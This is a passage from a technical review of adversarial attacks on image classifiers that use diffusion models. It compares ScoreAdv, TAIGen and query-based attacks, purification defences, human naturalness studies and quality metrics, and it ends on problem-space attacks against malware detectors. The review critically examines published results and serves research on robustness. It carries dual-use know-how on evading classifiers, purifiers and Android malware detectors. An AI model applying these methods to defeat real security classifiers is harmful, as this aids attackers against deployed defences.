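Each step subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, undoes the shrinking, and adds a smaller amount of new noise, σₜ · z. The predicted noise, η̂, also gives an estimate of the finished image at any point, x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · η̂)/√ᾱₜ, but the estimate is poor while xₜ is still mostly noise.

Many diffusion models also accept a label or a written prompt. In classifier-free guidance, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the label y and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

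η̃ = (1 + w) · η̂(with y) − w · η̂(without y)

A larger w produces images that fit the label more closely.

### Adding the target classifier's gradient

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, turn this process into a targeted attack. They use a ready-made diffusion model from OpenAI and leave its weights unchanged. The attacker chooses an intended label y and a wrong label y′ that f should report. At each step, the model first denoises towards class y, which gives x̄ₜ₋₁. The attack then moves the result:

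x̃ₜ₋₁ = x̄ₜ₋₁ + s · σₜ² · ∇ log f(y′ | x̄ₜ₋₁)

The gradient points in the direction that increases f's probability for y′ fastest, and s is the guidance strength. The next denoising step starts from x̃ₜ₋₁, removes some of what looks like noise and pulls the image back towards class y. Then the attack pushes it towards y′ again.

The factor σₜ² comes from a short calculation. Suppose the next image follows a normal distribution with centre μ and variance σ², and the attacker wants only images that f assigns to y′. The log-density of the wanted images is then −(x − μ)²/2σ² + log f(y′ | x), up to a constant. If log f is roughly linear near μ with slope g, this is approximately −(x − μ − σ²g)²/2σ² plus a constant, which is the same normal distribution with its centre moved by σ²g. FGSM also treats the classifier as linear, but here the approximation only has to hold over one small step.

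The calculation gives s = 1, but Huang and Tang use 0.3. They found that a larger s makes the attack succeed more often but lowers image quality. A very large s could also turn the image into a real example of y′, so f would be right to label it y′. Only the pull towards y works against this, much as the auxiliary classifier did in Song and colleagues' search.

The timing of the push is questionable. A common schedule raises β from 0.0001 at the first noising step to 0.02 at the last, and σₜ² is roughly βₜ. Generation runs in reverse, so a pixel with a gradient of 3 moves by 0.3 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.018 at the first denoising step and by only 0.00009 at the last. The push is therefore strongest when the image is mostly noise, and f has learned from clean images. Huang and Tang recognise this problem when they attack face-recognition systems, and there they take the gradient at the estimate x̂₀.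 The same argument applies to classifiers, but for those they take it at the noisy image. (An attacker can also skip the early steps. Attacking at more steps raised the success rate but could lower image quality.)

When the image is finished, the attack adds f's gradient to the starting noise and runs the process again, for a total of three rounds of 1,000 steps each. It keeps a result if f classifies it as y′. With two noise predictions per step, each starting point requires 6,000 passes through the diffusion network. Huang and Tang don't report how long that takes.

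### The reference picture

The attacker can also give ScoreAdv a real picture to imitate. A saliency map m marks the parts of the picture that matter most to f's recognition of class y, with values from 0 to 1. At each step, the attack adds the appropriate amount of noise to the real picture and blends it in:

xₜ₋₁ = (1 − m) · x̃ₜ₋₁ + m · (noised real picture)

Where m is 1, the real image completely replaces the generated one, so an output made with a reference is a mixture of the two.

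Huang and Tang call ScoreAdv's reference image optional, but their main results seem to depend on it. The attack needs a saliency map only when it has a reference. In a separate test of three kinds of saliency map, the figures for their preferred kind are identical to the main results, including a success rate of 97.6% against ResNet-50. They also report similarity to an original picture, which an image generated from noise alone doesn't have. They give no separate results for ScoreAdv without a reference, and no human labels.

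An earlier attack, AdvDiff (2024), also adds adversarial guidance to the denoising steps but, according to Huang and Tang, doesn't use a reference picture. In their tests, AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 92.1% of the time. Its images fooled nine other networks 49.7% of the time on average, compared with 51.2% for ScoreAdv, so the reference and the extra rounds made little difference to transferability.

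The face-recognition results look much stronger. The attacker wants the system to match a generated face to a chosen person's photograph. On one set of faces, images made to fool one recognition network also fooled a second network 97.5% of the time, while none of the seven other attacks exceeded 24.0%. But a generator that drew a face resembling the chosen person would also score well on both networks, and such a match would not clearly be a mistake.

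### Attacks that start from a real picture

*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to a real picture and removes it over 50 or 100 steps. During 3 to 20 of these steps, it applies repeated FGSM-like updates with momentum, which carries part of each update's direction into the next. Masks protect some pixels from the change. In the red channel, the mask comes from the diffusion network's attention, and in green and blue it comes from a map of the regions that a classifier associates with a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack is black-box only in the sense that it takes gradients from a surrogate classifier that the attacker controls and relies on transferability.

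Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also use a surrogate in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. They start with DDIM inversion, which runs a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards to find noise from which the model can rebuild a given picture. Small changes to this noise can alter the picture drastically, so they fine-tune a small set of extra weights until the model reliably reproduces that one picture. They then adjust the noise to fool the surrogate, keeping it within a fixed distance of its starting value.

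They separate the two stages because fooling a classifier conflicts with preserving the image. When they combined both goals in one objective, fewer attacks succeeded as they gave similarity more weight. Dunn and colleagues pretrained their GAN for the same reason.

Two additions made the images transfer better from a ResNet-50 surrogate. Guidance at individual denoising steps, as in ScoreAdv, raised the average success rate on other networks from 48.3% to 54.9%. Averaging the surrogate's gradient over intermediate estimates of the finished image raised it to 62.4% alone and to 75.3% when combined with step guidance. These versions approximate the gradient through the denoising steps. Calculating it exactly over fewer steps raised the rate to 88.0%.

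A surrogate may make different mistakes from f. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, avoid this by querying f itself. They invert a real picture over only the last 5 of 20 denoising steps. At each of these steps, they add small random changes u₁ to u_q to the latent code, decode the results, and read f's probabilities. If S is the log-probability of the strongest wrong class, the average of

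[S(x + h·uₖ) − S(x)]/h · uₖ

over the q changes estimates the gradient, with h setting the size of the changes. They then take a signed step, as in PGD. With at most 120 queries each time, and one extra round on the starting noise, this comes to 720 queries per picture.

Guiding the diffusion model towards the class that f ranks second, without the query-based changes, left ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 85.2%, while the query-based changes alone cut it to 20.8%. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from information about f's mistakes, rather than from moving a picture slightly towards what the diffusion model has learned about another class.

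An attacker who sees only the classifier's top label does worse. Chen and colleagues adapted Na and colleagues' attack to their own diffusion model, and it left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. The extra queries weakened the attack because they moved the images closer to the originals, up to the boundary of the correct class. Rounding the pixel values to save the images as 8-bit files then moved many of them back into that class.

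### How many generate from scratch?

The table compares the four attacks on ImageNet photographs. SSIM measures how similar an image is to its original and equals 1 when the two are identical. The networks differ between papers, so small differences in the success rates mean little.

| Attack | Starts from | Access | Test images | Success rate (%) | SSIM | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
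| ScoreAdv, Huang and Tang | Noise, optionally blended with a real picture | Gradients of f or a surrogate | 1,000 | 97.6 on the attacked ResNet-50, 51.2 on nine others | 0.83 | 3,000 denoising steps |
| TAIGen, Roy and colleagues | Real picture | Gradients of a surrogate | 512 | 68.8 on the attacked ResNet-34, 79.1 on seven others | 0.83, on faces | 6.6 to 12 seconds |
| Preference alignment, Jiang and colleagues | Real picture | Gradients of a surrogate | 1,000 | 99.7 on the attacked ResNet-50, 88.0 on nine others | 0.69 | Fine-tuning, then 10 rounds of 10 denoising steps |
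| Query attack, Chen and colleagues | Real picture | Output probabilities of f | 1,000 | 87.9 on eleven networks | 0.68, with 360 queries | 720 queries |

Only ScoreAdv can start from pure noise, and its main results apparently also used real pictures, so none of the success rates in the table is clearly for images generated from scratch. All four papers describe their attacks as unrestricted or compare them with unrestricted attacks, but "unrestricted" here usually means only that the attack has no limit on pixel changes. TAIGen does limit pixel changes, typically to 4 or 8 of 255 brightness levels.

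The success rates also include some mistakes the networks make without any attack. The eleven networks in Chen and colleagues' study misclassified 10.6% of the unaltered pictures, and those in Jiang and colleagues' study misclassified 6.8%. Oddly, TAIGen fooled networks it hadn't targeted more often than the one it attacked. It fooled one of them, a small network called SqueezeNet, 96.4% of the time. Adding noise to a picture and then removing it might be enough to make a weak network misclassify it, but Roy and colleagues don't report how often this happens on ImageNet without an attack.

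TAIGen's images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio, another measure of similarity to the original, of about 22 to 23 decibels on CIFAR-10. On faces the ratio was 28.4 to 29.2 in the settings that succeeded over 99% of the time, and it exceeded 30 only in settings that succeeded 77.8% of the time or less. These figures come from the TAIGen paper's own tables and contradict its statement that the ratio stays above 30 on every dataset.

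The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a whole set of images with a reference set, so it does not need a matching original for each image. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. Values from different papers are not comparable because they depend on the reference set. Huang and Tang report 44.9 and Chen and colleagues report 59.6, but even unaltered images score 57.8 against the reference set that Chen and colleagues used.

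Chen and colleagues tested NatADiff (2025), which generates images from scratch, alongside attacks that edit real pictures. All the attacks relied on surrogate models. The table shows accuracy under each attack, averaged over the eleven networks.

| Attack | Starts from | Accuracy left (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alignment, exact gradient | Real picture | 17.7 | 72.0 |
| Preference alignment, approximate gradient | Real picture | 28.0 | 65.2 |
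| NatADiff | Noise | 34.3 | 66.1 |
| ACA | Real picture | 38.6 | 64.8 |
| DiffAttack | Real picture | 39.4 | 65.4 |

These figures show no clear advantage or disadvantage to generating from scratch. NatADiff's result is the least certain, because its prompt names both the true class and the target class. If some of its pictures contain the target class, f's label for them may be correct. The definition of success also seems to matter a great deal. Huang and Tang list a success rate of 6.6% for NatADiff on a vision transformer, ViT-B, while Chen and colleagues found that it left ViT-B with 37.7% accuracy. One paper may have counted only a particular wrong label as a success, and the other any wrong label.

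### Why diffusion replaced GANs, and what it costs

Huang and Tang prefer diffusion models for their stable training, better images and wider coverage of the data. All three advantages are related to the training loss. A diffusion network only has to predict known noise, so it isn't trained against a second network that might become too strong or too weak. It also has to denoise every training image, so it can't reduce its loss by ignoring part of the data, as a GAN's generator sometimes does.

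Ready-made models are probably just as important to attackers. A single diffusion model can cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Jiang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, which accepts written prompts. None of the four attacks trains a generator from scratch. Dunn and colleagues also started from a ready-made GAN, but they had to finetune it against f, whereas ScoreAdv changes only the sampling.

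The price is time. TAIGen takes at least 6.6 seconds for one photograph, far longer than a trained AT-GAN takes for a digit. (The photographs are much larger, so part of the gap has nothing to do with diffusion.)

Roy and colleagues claim that their method, TAIGen, reduces generation time tenfold and needs only 3 to 20 sampling steps. That count includes only the steps at which TAIGen attacks, out of the 50 or 100 it runs in total. On ImageNet, it also takes 20 gradient steps at each attacked step, or 400 per image. The tenfold figure compares TAIGen's 12 seconds with the 125 seconds reported in ACA's own paper, so differences in hardware may explain part of it. TAIGen's time falls to 6.6 seconds if it stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the image.

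Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, in which attacking at every active step was four to five times as fast as changing only the starting noise and running the remaining steps for each query. The two versions were about equally successful and ran on the same type of processor.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

Some adversarially trained networks offered almost no protection. Chen and colleagues attacked four of them, all based on the Inception design and dating from about 2018. With 720 queries, the attack reduced their average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%, lower than the 12.1% it left on undefended networks. The attack queries the defended network directly, so it can work even if the defence is unlike any the attacker has seen before.

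Jiang and colleagues obtained similar results with a surrogate. Their strongest attack fooled three such Inception networks between 71.4% and 73.6% of the time, compared with an average of 74.8% for undefended networks. But it fooled an adversarially trained vision transformer only 42.1% of the time, while the older and generally weaker ACA fooled it 51.1% of the time. The choice of defended network can change both the success rate and the ranking of the attacks.

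TAIGen fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 96.1% of the time and four adversarially trained networks 49.2% to 57.4% of the time. Even the lower rates may overstate the attack's effect, because the adversarially trained networks also misclassified 31.5% to 37.4% of unaltered pictures. If Roy and colleagues counted those errors as successes, the attack added only 18 to 23 percentage points.

The most successful diffusion attacks were against the old Inception networks, and the more resistant networks still classified many of the images correctly. These results therefore don't show that diffusion attacks defeat adversarial training in general.

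### Purification

Diffusion models can also defend a classifier. Purification adds noise to every incoming image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to the classifier. The best-known version is DiffPure (2022). Suppose the defender stops adding noise at the step where ᾱₜ = 0.9. The original pixel values are scaled to about 95%, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. An adversarial perturbation of 0.03 shrinks to 0.028, less than a tenth of the noise, so the denoising is likely to remove it too. The noise is too weak to hide large shapes, so the model restores them. A changed outline or texture may therefore survive, especially if it resembles the model's training images.

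Images from diffusion attacks should be harder to purify than PGD's because they have already passed through a denoiser, and Huang and Tang found that they were. DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, lowered PGD's success rate by 51.2 percentage points, AdvDiff's by 20.4 and ScoreAdv's by 18.7. The advantage was smaller against two purifiers that don't use diffusion. They lowered ScoreAdv's success rate by 17.6 and 25.3 points, and that of S²I-FGSM, an attack that makes ordinary bounded perturbations, by 13.3 and 25.2.

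Jiang and colleagues found that DiffPure had almost no effect on the preference alignment attack, which fooled an adversarially trained Inception network 72.5% of the time without purification and 71.2% with it. Purification also raised the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures from 6.8% to 15.4%.

TAIGen was less successful on CIFAR-10, where a classifier protected by DiffPure still labelled 65.1% of the attacked images correctly. Roy and colleagues present this as the lowest accuracy among six attacks, compared with 70.6% for AutoAttack, a standard set of perturbation attacks. They took the other five figures from earlier papers and give the limit on TAIGen's perturbation as 8/255 in one place and 4/255 in another. They also warn that stopping early makes the images easier to purify, so TAIGen's fastest version is its weakest against DiffPure.

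An attacker who knows about the purifier can choose changes that will still fool the classifier after purification, even if they start from an ordinary perturbation of a real picture. Alotaibi and Ahmed list a known method for this, which calculates gradients through the purifier one segment at a time.

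## Are generated adversarial inputs more natural than perturbed ones?

Generated images look more natural than heavily perturbed real images, but there is no good evidence that they look more natural than slightly perturbed ones. When Xiao and colleagues changed each pixel of a photograph by at most 0.01, people picked the altered version as more realistic about half the time. GAN images made by Song and colleagues and by Dunn and colleagues did much worse in comparable tests.

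"Natural" can refer to three properties. An input has label validity if people see the intended class, naturalness if they can't tell it from real data, and plausibility if it could occur in its domain. A digit under heavy PGD noise can keep a valid label but look unnatural, while a crisp 9 from a generator that was asked for a 4 looks natural but has the wrong label. A realistic picture of a stop sign in a font that no road authority uses may be both valid and natural, but it is implausible because drivers would see such a sign only if an attacker put it up. Papers on image attacks rarely test plausibility, because almost any grid of pixel values makes a usable image file.

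### How selection harms label validity

Suppose a generator produces the wrong class 1% of the time, and the classifier errs on 1% of the images that show the right class. If an attacker requests 10,000 images of a 4, 100 of them will show some other digit. The classifier will label nearly all of these correctly, but because the labels differ from the requested 4, an automatic count will record about 100 false successes. The classifier will also misclassify 99 of the 9,900 correct 4s. About half of the 199 apparent successes will therefore be the generator's mistakes.

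In general, if the generator's error rate is e and the classifier errs on a share r of the correctly drawn images, the share of apparent successes that are valid is approximately

(1 − e)r / (e + (1 − e)r)

With e fixed at 1%, this share depends heavily on the classifier:

| Classifier's error rate on correctly drawn images | Valid share of apparent successes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
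| 0.1% | 9% |

An automatic count of successes is therefore least reliable against the most accurate classifiers. If a classifier errs on 0.1% of images, the generator can draw the wrong class at most about once in 9,000 attempts for 90% of the counted successes to be valid.

An attack is meant to raise r, but it can also raise e. Dunn and colleagues measured the combined effect by attacking Wong and Kolter's certified MNIST network with their GAN, both before and after the GAN's adversarial finetuning. They kept only the images that fooled the network and asked crowd workers to label them. Without finetuning, 66% of images from the untargeted attack were valid, compared with an average of 58% for the targeted attacks. With finetuning, both figures were 80%. For the untargeted attack, the number of valid images per invalid one rose from about two to four.

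Validity could have risen even if finetuning made the generator draw worse digits. Suppose that out of 10,000 images, the original GAN produced 66 valid ones that fooled the network and 34 botched ones, while the finetuned GAN produced 4,000 and 1,000. These invented numbers match the reported 66% and 80%, but botched digits would have become about 30 times as common. Validity would have risen only because valid images that fooled the network had become about 60 times as common.

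The 80% is also not directly comparable with the 88.8% that Song and colleagues reported against the same network, because they took a majority vote of five workers per image, whereas Dunn and colleagues apparently counted individual judgements. If each worker independently agreed with the intended label 80% of the time, a majority of five would agree with it 94% of the time. Majority voting probably raises agreement by less than that in practice, because workers tend to disagree about the same ambiguous images.

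A majority vote can also hide such ambiguity. In Song and colleagues' study, all five workers gave the same label to only about half of the generated images, with some variation between datasets. Many of the others would still count as successes, even though one or two of the five workers chose a different label. The paper doesn't report how often workers agreed unanimously on real images, so some of this disagreement may come from carelessness.

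Some newer papers define success without human labels. Huang and Tang define an unrestricted adversarial example as any output that the generator produces for an intended label y and the classifier f assigns to the attacker's target class. Under this definition, a generator that ignored y and produced examples of the target class would succeed every time.

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) includes human judgements of whether the attack preserved a particular object. Five annotators saw two images at a time and voted on whether they showed the "same item". Their instructions were to accept a similar overall shape and ignore added or missing accessories, but to reject an object that looked excessively distorted. This task is easier than naming the object without help, because the other image shows the annotators what to look for. The votes also don't measure naturalness, since an obviously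 artificial picture of a toy can still show the same toy.

### Can people tell generated images from real ones?

Song and colleagues tested naturalness by pairing each adversarial image with a random real one from MNIST and asking workers which was artificial. A worker who can't tell them apart will be right 50% of the time on average. Song and colleagues ran the same test on PGD images, using the larger perturbation limits at which PGD matched their own attack's success rates.

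Dunn and colleagues gave their workers a harder task. After studying examples of real digits, each worker had to find the one generated image among ten. The workers missed it about 50% of the time, compared with the 90% expected if the images had been perfectly realistic. Dunn and colleagues also ran a two-image test like Song and colleagues', in which workers mistook the generated image for the real one 24% of the time.

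We can compare the two kinds of test by assuming that some artificial images are obvious and that workers guess on the rest. If a share s is obvious, workers will be right s + (1 − s)/2 of the time with two images and s + (1 − s)/10 of the time with ten. The last column of the table gives the value of s that fits each result.

| Adversarial images | Target network | Images shown | Artificial image found (%) | Obvious images, s (%) |
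|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.31 | Raghunathan and colleagues' | 2 | 92.9 | 86 |
| Latent search | Raghunathan and colleagues' | 2 | 76.8 | 54 |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | Wong and Kolter's | 2 | 87.6 | 75 |
| Latent search | Wong and Kolter's | 2 | 78.2 | 56 |
| Finetuned GAN | Wong and Kolter's | 2 | 76 | 52 |
| Finetuned GAN | Wong and Kolter's | 10 | about 50 | about 44 |
| Same GAN without finetuning | Wong and Kolter's | 10 | 47 | 41 |
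| Finetuned GAN | Undefended | 10 | about 40 | about 33 |

People are not always either certain or guessing blindly, so s is only a rough guide. Still, the two tests of the finetuned GAN give similar values, and both suggest that around half of its images could pass for real digits. The latent search gives similar figures. In the two-image test, the results for the two GAN attacks on Wong and Kolter's network differ by only about two percentage points, which is too little to rank them, especially as different workers took part.

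The PGD results apply only to large, visible perturbations. An attacker who cared about appearance could choose a smaller ε and accept fewer successes. Song and colleagues' comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that, when a network resists small perturbations, generated images can look less damaged than real images perturbed enough to fool it as often.

Most of the unnaturalness in Dunn and colleagues' images seems to come from the GAN itself. Workers found the generated image 47% of the time when the GAN had no finetuning, only about three percentage points less often than with finetuning. In both cases the images had to fool the network, so the test doesn't show how realistic the GAN's ordinary output was. Without finetuning, workers overlooked the generated image 68% of the time when it was a 9, but only 42% when it was a 1.

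Dunn and colleagues also gave workers a reason to look carefully by paying a bonus that nearly doubled the fee for each generated image they found. People who saw such an image in ordinary use, without knowing that one in ten was generated, would probably miss it more often.

Song and colleagues' definition covers only images that look realistic to people. If "realistic" means that people can't tell the images from real data, these results show that about half of the images from their own attack don't meet the definition. Dunn and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting any image with a recognisable class and measuring realism separately.

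Distance from the training data is a poor substitute for asking people whether an image looks natural. Dunn and colleagues picked ten generated digits that looked like the training data and searched the training set for the nearest match to each, measured by the largest difference in any pixel. The closest match was still 0.838 away, over eight times the certificate's ε = 0.1. But a real digit can also differ this much from its neighbours, because moving a stroke by one pixel turns some black pixels white. The large distance shows that the GAN hadn't copied its training images, but the digits may still look natural.

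### Human studies of diffusion images

Diffusion models make sharper images than the GANs in these tests, but the evidence from human raters is limited. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing unrestricted adversarial images on people, reviews earlier papers. Many did not evaluate image quality, others used only automated scores, and, according to the review, none of the studies with human raters measured imperceptibility adequately.

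Its own study had 346 participants and covered three attacks that change an image's colours and three that use diffusion models. None of the six met its standard for imperceptibility. These attacks alter existing pictures, so participants were judging whether an image looked modified. An image generated from noise has no original, and it could look natural without resembling any particular photograph. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that diffusion makes edits invisible, but only indirect evidence about generation from scratch.

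*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) is closer to generation from scratch. It used a diffusion model trained on MNIST to turn noise into digits near the boundaries between a neural network's classes, then studied how people perceived them. Images from earlier methods were often so unrecognisable that participants classified them almost at random. The diffusion model kept the images close enough to real handwriting to influence what people saw.

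That supports the naturalness of generated inputs but casts doubt on their labels. The images were meant to reveal and manipulate differences in human perception, so a digit that one person read as a 4 and another as a 9 was a useful result. An attacker who searches near the same boundaries may find similar images that look like real handwriting but have no agreed label, so it isn't clearly a mistake if f classifies one as a 9.

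### What quality scores measure

The Inception Score uses a separate classifier to judge a set of generated images. If p(y | x) gives the classifier's probabilities for one image and p(y) is their average over all the images, the score is

exp(average over x of KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y)))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the probabilities for single images differ a lot from the average. With ten classes, the score is 10 if the classifier is certain about every image and the images cover all classes equally. It is 1 if every image gets the same probabilities. (This is the score that fell sharply when Dunn and colleagues finetuned BigGAN.)

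To compute the FID, a network, usually Inception-v3, reduces each generated and each real image to a list of features. The FID then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

For a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2.

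Neither formula contains the intended label. Suppose a generator draws a perfect 9 whenever the attacker asks for a 4, and vice versa. If the attacker requests both digits equally often, the full set of images is the same as a correct generator's, and so are both scores. But every 4 and 9 has the wrong label, so an accurate classifier would appear to fail on all of them.

A t-SNE plot, such as the one Wang and colleagues used for AT-GAN, could reveal this complete swap. If the points were coloured by intended label, the swapped digits would appear in the wrong groups. But the plot can't confirm the label of any particular image. A 4 that a few extra pixels have turned into a 9 may still appear among the other 4s.

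Huang and Tang base their claim that ScoreAdv's images are the most natural on scores of this kind. Some of their results appear below, along with LPIPS, which measures how far a network's features for an image are from those for its original. Lower FID and LPIPS are better, as is higher SSIM.

| Attack | Method | FID | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Bounded perturbation | 72.7 | 0.276 | 0.654 |
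| S²I-FGSM | Bounded perturbation | 51.0 | 0.158 | 0.830 |
| AdvDiffuser | Diffusion | 45.4 | 0.137 | 0.830 |
| ScoreAdv | Diffusion | 44.9 | 0.124 | 0.832 |

ScoreAdv scores much better than PGD but only slightly better than S²I-FGSM, and ScoreAdv and S²I-FGSM are almost equal on SSIM. On all three measures, the two perturbation attacks differ more from each other than S²I-FGSM does from ScoreAdv, so these scores give little reason to prefer diffusion to perturbation in general.

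The scores also don't measure whether classifiers label the images correctly. ScoreAdv's images had the lowest (best) FID even though they fooled Inception-v3, the type of network usually used to compute FID, 46.7% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues add two aesthetic scores, which don't require comparison with the original image. On one, NIMA-AVA, real photographs averaged 4.99, versions that Stable Diffusion rebuilt without any attack scored 5.13, and adversarial versions averaged 5.39. A picture can't be more natural than a real photograph, so the score must measure something other than naturalness, probably the polished look that Stable Diffusion gives its pictures. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't fully capture visual consistency, and they supplement them with example images rather than a human study.

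### Would software recognise the images as synthetic?

Software may still detect traces of the generator in an image that people accept as real, and a defender could then reject the image without knowing its correct label. Neither Huang and Tang nor Jiang and colleagues test a detector of synthetic images as a defence. The defences they test purify, compress or otherwise transform the input, or make the classifier more resistant.

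In *SCOOTER*, GPT-4o judged the same kinds of images as the human participants and consistently detected the adversarial images from four of the six attacks. Because GPT-4o is a general-purpose AI model from 2024, its failure to do so for the other two attacks doesn't show that they would escape a specialised detector or a newer model.

Detection would also be of limited use to a defender. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 images sent to a service are generated attacks. A detector that catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the other images would catch 90 attacks and flag about 2,000 harmless images. Many harmless images are now synthetic too, so even a perfect detector of generated images would reject some legitimate users' pictures. An attacker can also alter a generated image to fool the detector, as Awad and colleagues do with their trained network, although this adds a perturbation, which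 generating the image was meant to avoid.

### Are errors on realistic inputs just ordinary errors?

The data manifold is the thin surface that realistic inputs are thought to occupy within the space of all possible inputs. Most grids of 784 pixel values look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like digits. Changing a real digit's slant or thickness can move it along the surface, while adding pixel noise can move it off. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele use this distinction to argue that attacks that stay on the surface expose different weaknesses from attacks that leave it.

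They start from the fact that training and test images both come from the manifold. An ordinary perturbation usually moves an image off it, so test accuracy is a poor guide to how a classifier will respond. A realistic adversarial image stays on the manifold and could in principle have been in the test set. If the classifier gets that image wrong, it has failed to generalise from its training data, just as it does on any misclassified test image. More data or better training should then reduce such mistakes.

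Their experiments support this. As the training set grew and test error fell, attacks that stayed on the manifold succeeded less often, while ordinary perturbations kept working. Training on adversarial images from the manifold also improved accuracy on normal test images. If the argument is right, generating realistic adversarial inputs is mainly a way to find test errors, and defending against such inputs doesn't require giving up accuracy.

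The argument depends on knowing where the manifold is. Stutz and colleagues knew the exact manifold for an artificial dataset of letters. For real photographs, an attacker has only a learned generator, whose outputs may lie off the manifold, and the human tests suggest that many do. If people recognise around half of a GAN's adversarial digits as artificial, those digits are not typical of real data, and the errors they cause can't all be ordinary test errors. A poor generator can also do harm in training, as Poursaeed and colleagues found with images from the AC-GAN search.

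Even with a perfect generator, attacking a classifier would differ from measuring its test error, because test error is an average over the images that normally occur, while an attacker chooses which images to use. Suppose a classifier fails on a set of realistic images that make up one in a million of the images it normally receives. A test set of 10,000 images would contain none of them 99% of the time, so two classifiers with the same measured accuracy could differ in whether they have this weakness. A search of the generator's latent space might find it in a few hundred steps.

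Song and colleagues attribute both perturbation attacks and their own attack to covariate shift, meaning that the classifier's inputs are distributed differently from its training data. Standard training doesn't guarantee accuracy in that case. This explanation is compatible with the manifold argument, because an attacker can change how often each kind of image occurs without leaving the manifold. But it weakens the conclusion that such errors are ordinary, because errors that are ordinary in kind may still be much more frequent under attack than any normal test would predict.

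Stutz and colleagues' argument also applies only to images with a clear true label. An image can lie on the manifold and look realistic without having one, since real handwriting includes digits that fall between a 4 and a 9.

### Fooling rate, validity and naturalness

An attacker wants an input that fools f, keeps its label and looks real, but improving one of these often makes another worse. Dunn and colleagues saw this as conflicting gradients during training. An attack that optimises mainly for fooling f can do very badly on the other two. Dunn and colleagues describe an earlier MNIST attack by Sharif and colleagues whose success rate fell from 8.34% to 0.83% once Sharif and colleagues removed the digits that people would probably not understand, so nine out of ten apparent successes were useless. Ren and colleagues had a similar problem with film reviews when they left out the discriminators.

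A more robust target makes the trade-off worse. Against an undefended network, 90% of the images from Dunn and colleagues' untargeted attack were valid, and workers overlooked 60% of them among real digits. Against Wong and Kolter's network, the figures were 80% and 50%. In the small pilot study by Zhao and colleagues, digits made to fool the more accurate classifier also looked handwritten to fewer people. This is probably because a better classifier makes fewer mistakes on clear, typical images, so the attacker has to use stranger ones.

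With diffusion models, the attacker can often directly control the trade-off between success and similarity to the original image. Jiang and colleagues' strongest attack, which adjusts the starting noise, fooled other networks 88.0% of the time with an SSIM of 0.69. When they adjusted the numerical form of the written prompt instead, the success rate fell to 62.1%, but the SSIM rose to 0.82 and the LPIPS distance fell from 0.23 to 0.09. These figures don't measure how many images kept their labels.

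A better method can sometimes improve both attack success and image quality. When Huang and Tang replaced one kind of saliency map with another in ScoreAdv, the success rate against ResNet-50 rose from 93.1% to 97.6% and the FID fell from 54.6 to 44.9. *SCOOTER* also found almost no correlation between how imperceptible people judged images to be and how well they transferred to other classifiers. The trade-off is therefore clearest when an attacker increases the strength of a single method, and an attack that fools more classifiers than another doesn't necessarily produce worse-looking images.

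## What does generation from scratch offer outside image classification?

An image classifier works on pixels, so an attacker who has calculated the right pixel values can save them as an image and submit it. Many other classifiers work on features extracted from the object. A malware detector, for example, may reduce each program to a list of zeros and ones that records which system functions the program calls, and classify the list. An attacker may easily find a list that the detector labels harmless, but the list is useless unless a working program corresponds to it.

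In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that represent them. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z). An attacker who has found features x′ that would fool the classifier must still find an object z′ with φ(z′) = x′. There may be no such object, or several, and there is usually no formula for finding one. A neural network's mapping from pixels to features is at least differentiable, so its gradients show how to change an image. The mapping from programs to features usually isn't differentiable, so the attacker has to search for changes to the program that move its features in roughly the right direction.

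Changing a real object can also change features that the attacker meant to leave alone, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature and labels a program malicious if the total is above zero. A malicious program scores 1.5, and adding a feature with a weight of −2 would lower that to −0.5, so the attack works in feature space. But if adding that feature to the real program requires adding two others, each with a weight of 0.4, the real score is 0.3 and the detector still catches it.

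Outside images, plausibility depends mainly on function. A picture of a stop sign only has to look right, but a program must also run without crashing to be useful to an attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues call the function an object must keep its preserved semantics, and use "plausibility" only for whether it would pass a person's inspection. They propose checking preserved semantics by running the same tests on the original and altered versions, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. They also require an attack to withstand routine processing, such as the removal of unused code.

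Attacks on malware detectors are practical. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues added code from harmless apps to malicious ones. The altered malware evaded a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, and each altered app took a few minutes to produce.

They define an attack as a sequence of changes to an existing object. An object generated from scratch has no original to compare it with, so the attacker has to test directly whether it functions as intended. How hard that is depends on the domain.

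### Malware has to keep working

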